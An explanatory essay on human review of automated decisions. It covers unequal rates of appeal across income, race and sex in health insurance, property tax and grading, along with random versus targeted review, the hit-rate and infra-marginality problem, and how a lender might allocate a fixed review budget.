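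Income affects who asks for a review. Yaver (2024) surveyed 1,340 US adults for *Rationing by Inconvenience* and found that less affluent patients were less likely to appeal health insurance denials. Someone earning $25,000 a year was 9 percentage points less likely to appeal than someone earning $100,000, according to the Scholars Strategy Network's summary of the research, *How Health Insurance Denials Induce Administrative Burdens, and How to Fix It*. Black patients on Medicaid were also less likely to win when they did appeal.

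Horný and colleagues examined 51,299 denied claims from privately insured patients and found that patients from historically marginalised racial groups were generally less likely to contest a denial, but more likely to succeed when they did. Even so, Black and Hispanic patients' bills fell by less on average than white patients' bills. Patients with household incomes below $50,000 contested less often and won less often. Education made no detectable difference. The records do not show whether the patient or the doctor's office challenged the denial, so part of the gap may come from clinics that can't afford staff to contest denials.

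Suppose half of the wrongly refused applicants in the lender's group A ask for review, but only 30% of those in group B do. If reviewers reverse 40% of the wrong refusals they see in both groups, they correct 80 in A and 24 in B. The wrong-refusal rate falls to 4% in A and 8.8% in B. Both groups are better off, but B's rate is now 2.2 times A's, up from twice.

### Does helping people to appeal close the gap?

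Property tax is a useful test because US counties often value homes with a formula and let owners appeal. In *The Assessment Gap*, Avenancio-Leon and Howard (2021) use records from Cook County, which includes Chicago, to show that minority homeowners appeal less often, win less often when they appeal, and typically get smaller reductions when they win.

Holz, Novgorodsky and Simon (2024), in *Racial Inequality in Property Tax Appeals*, ran an experiment with homeowners in Indianapolis to find out why. Only 40% of Black and Hispanic owners knew they could appeal, compared with 64% of other owners, although a larger share of Black and Hispanic owners said they would like to appeal. The researchers told one group of owners the average saving, gave a second group a step-by-step guide as well, and gave a third group both, plus a promise of money if an appeal saved them little or nothing.

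The promise of money raised minority owners' appeal rate by 14.4 percentage points compared with the guide, while information about the average saving had no effect on them. Other owners responded to the information but not to the promise. Holz and colleagues infer that minority owners expected the county to treat them unfairly and so learned little about their own chances from what an average owner saved.

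The help led many more people in both groups to appeal, but only the non-minority owners won reductions as a result. In a second experiment, county assessors were less likely to answer minority owners who wrote to ask for help with an appeal, even when the owners mentioned evidence that the valuation was too high. Holz and colleagues conclude that appeals do not remedy biased valuations. An organisation that makes it easier to ask for a review therefore also has to check how its reviewers respond.

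Men and women can also differ in how often they ask for a review. Women in the Indianapolis control group were 43% less likely to appeal than men, and information about the average saving closed that gap. At a large US university, male students were 18.6% more likely than female students to receive a favourable grade change, and Li and Zafar (2023) found in *Ask and You Shall Receive* that men also asked for regrades more often.

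Horný recommends an online form that people can fill in at any hour, because those with inflexible jobs can't spend an afternoon on the phone. A bank could put a review button in the refusal message and require no new evidence. It could also review every refusal unless the person declines, which would remove the differences in who asks but cost nearly as much as reviewing them all.

Relying on requests also gives organisations less reason to avoid mistakes. Horný and Hoagland point out that automation has made it much cheaper for insurers to issue denials they later overturn. If few people appeal, an insurer can save money on wrong denials while truthfully telling regulators that everyone had a right to human review.

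### Random review

Under random review, each decision has a known chance of being reviewed by a person, regardless of its score. Confident mistakes, which an uncertainty trigger misses, therefore appear in a random sample about as often as they do among all decisions. Random review also keeps an agency from finding more wrong claims in one group just because it checked that group more.

The IRS uses both random and targeted audits. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, a 2022 study carried out with the IRS, used 71,900 line-by-line audits of randomly chosen taxpayers from 2010 to 2014 and 791,900 audits from 2014 of taxpayers the IRS had selected for risk. The researchers trained their models on the random audits because targeted audits reveal errors only where the IRS decided to look. The random sample was stratified, meaning the IRS divided taxpayers into classes and sampled each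 separately. If the sampling rates differ, analysts have to give more weight to classes with fewer audits per taxpayer.

Random choice can also expose reviewers' mistakes. If the bank distributes files among its officers at random, each officer gets a similar mixture, so one who refuses far more of group B's applicants than colleagues do is probably stricter with that group. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull used the same idea in their study of New York judges. The bank can also give a random share of reviewed files to a second officer who sees neither the first officer's decision nor the model's.

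Two officers may still make the same mistake. The bank could learn whether refused applicants would have repaid by lending to a small random sample of them and accepting some extra defaults.

The main drawback of random review is that most reviews find no errors. In the earlier benefits example, 1,000 random checks found about 20 wrong claims. Measuring each group's error rate takes even more work. If the model is wrong in about 10% of a group's cases, the organisation needs roughly 380 reviews from that group to estimate the rate to within three percentage points. If the group makes up a fifth of applicants, the organisation needs about 1,900 random reviews to get that many. Sampling the group more heavily would save time, but people would then be selected for review partly because of their group, so a small organisation may have to combine several years of random results instead.

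People with an equal chance of review can still face unequal burdens. An unannounced home visit is worse for someone with an insecure tenancy, and strict penalties for small errors hurt people whose paperwork is complicated. Where possible, an agency should pay first, check the file in the background, and contact the person only if something looks wrong. Yaver similarly proposes replacing advance approvals in health insurance, which keep patients waiting, with random audits of doctors' prescribing.

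### Four comparisons that test a trigger

An organisation can test any trigger by comparing referral rates, waiting times, reversal rates and errors found per review across groups. The figures below are invented. They cover 1,000 second reviews of refusals in each group, after which an experienced reviewer rechecked every file without seeing the earlier decisions.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
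| Referral rate, as a share of all applicants | 12% | 25% |
| Median wait after referral | 3 days | 6 days |
| Refusals reversed, per 100 reviews | 12 | 8 |
| Errors found (reversals the recheck confirmed), per 100 reviews | 10 | 7 |
| All wrong refusals identified by the recheck, per 100 reviews | 15 | 20 |

B's higher referral rate is not necessarily a disadvantage, because these reviews can only add approvals. The longer wait is a disadvantage, especially for people who are still refused. The bank should find out whether B's files go to a busier team or officers ask B's applicants for more documents.

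The recheck showed that the model's refusals were wrong more often in group B, even though reviewers reversed a smaller share of them. Reviewers caught 10 of every 15 wrong refusals in A but only 7 of every 20 in B, so their work widened the gap between the groups. Without the recheck, a manager could easily have concluded from the lower reversal rate that the model was more often right in B and that reviewing its refusals there was a waste of time.

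With 100 reviews per group, a difference between 12 and 8 reversals could easily be chance. At the same rates, 1,000 reviews per group would produce 120 and 80 reversals, a difference unlikely to be chance. The bank should also make these comparisons separately for each trigger. If it combined second looks with fraud checks, a high referral rate could reflect extra help, extra suspicion or both.

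### Why hit rates can mislead

For extra scrutiny, the usual measure is the hit rate, the share of checks that find something wrong. The economist Gary Becker proposed using outcomes like this to test for discrimination. If checks on one group find problems less often, the agency may be checking that group on weaker evidence. The test is appealing because an agency usually has the figures already, but it can give the wrong answer.

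Suppose an agency accurately estimates the chance that each claim is wrong. In group A, 100 people have a 30% chance and 100 have a 50% chance. In group B, 100 people have a 30% chance and 100 have a 70% chance. If the agency checks everyone with a chance of 30% or more, its hit rate is 40% in A and 50% in B. The agency applied the same rule to both groups, but under the test it appears harder on A because A's hit rate is lower.

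Now suppose the agency treats B more harshly. It checks members of A only at 50% or above, but still checks members of B at 30% or above. The hit rate is 50% in both groups, so the test detects no discrimination. But the agency is checking 100 members of B on evidence that would not have led it to check anyone in A.

A hit rate is an average over everyone checked, including people far above the cut-off. Only the results for people the agency just barely decided to check reveal its standard. Researchers call this the infra-marginality problem. In the second case, the marginal hit rate is 50% for A and 30% for B, which reveals the difference in standards. The agency could also compare referral rates among people with the same estimated risk. Both methods require the risk estimates to be equally accurate for each group, which random reviews can help to establish.

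Success rates on appeal have the same weakness. In Horný and colleagues' data, patients from marginalised groups were more likely to win when they contested a denial, but this doesn't show that insurers favoured them. The researchers suggest that some of these patients may have contested only denials that were clearly wrong.

Aiming for a high hit rate can also increase racial disparities. The IRS does not know taxpayers' race when it selects audits, yet Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, estimate that it audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. They simulated different ways of choosing audits among people who claim a tax credit for low earners. Minimising the share of audits that found nothing tended to increase the audit rate for Black taxpayers, while looking for the largest amounts of unreported tax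 did not.

### Dividing a fixed number of reviews

Suppose the lender can still review only 200 of its 2,600 refusals each month. It could pick 40 of those at random from all 2,600 before choosing the other 160. If it chose the other cases first and sampled from what was left, the random reviews would no longer represent its refusals as a whole. After a year it would have about 185 random reviews from group B, enough to estimate, to within about six percentage points, what share of B's refusals are wrong. It should also review a separate sample of approvals, after paying out the loans, to look for any it should have refused.

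Where people have a legal right to human review, the lender must grant their requests even after it has used up its review budget. If it has budgeted for 160 reviews and 100 people ask, it has 60 left. If 300 ask, it has to hire more reviewers or automate fewer decisions.

The lender can divide the remaining 60 between serious refusals and uncertain ones. Suppose reviewers correct 15 errors per 100 reviews of refusals just below the cut-off, but only eight per 100 reviews of the most serious refusals. If a wrong refusal in the serious cases does twice as much harm, those eight corrections prevent slightly more harm than the 15.

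If reviewers handle group B's files badly, using this calculation for the whole budget could again send every review to group A. The random reviews and the right to request one ensure that some of B's refusals still reach a person, and rechecks can show that the problem lies with the reviewers.

*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* deals with a similar conflict in tax audits. The aims include detecting unpaid tax, estimating how much goes unpaid across the population, avoiding needless audits, and distributing audits fairly across incomes and other groups. The researchers chose not to use a single, fixed measure of performance for all these aims.

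The lender can then put all 200 files in one queue without telling reviewers why each was selected. Officers might become defensive if they knew a file came from an applicant's complaint, or read it less carefully if they knew it came from the random sample.
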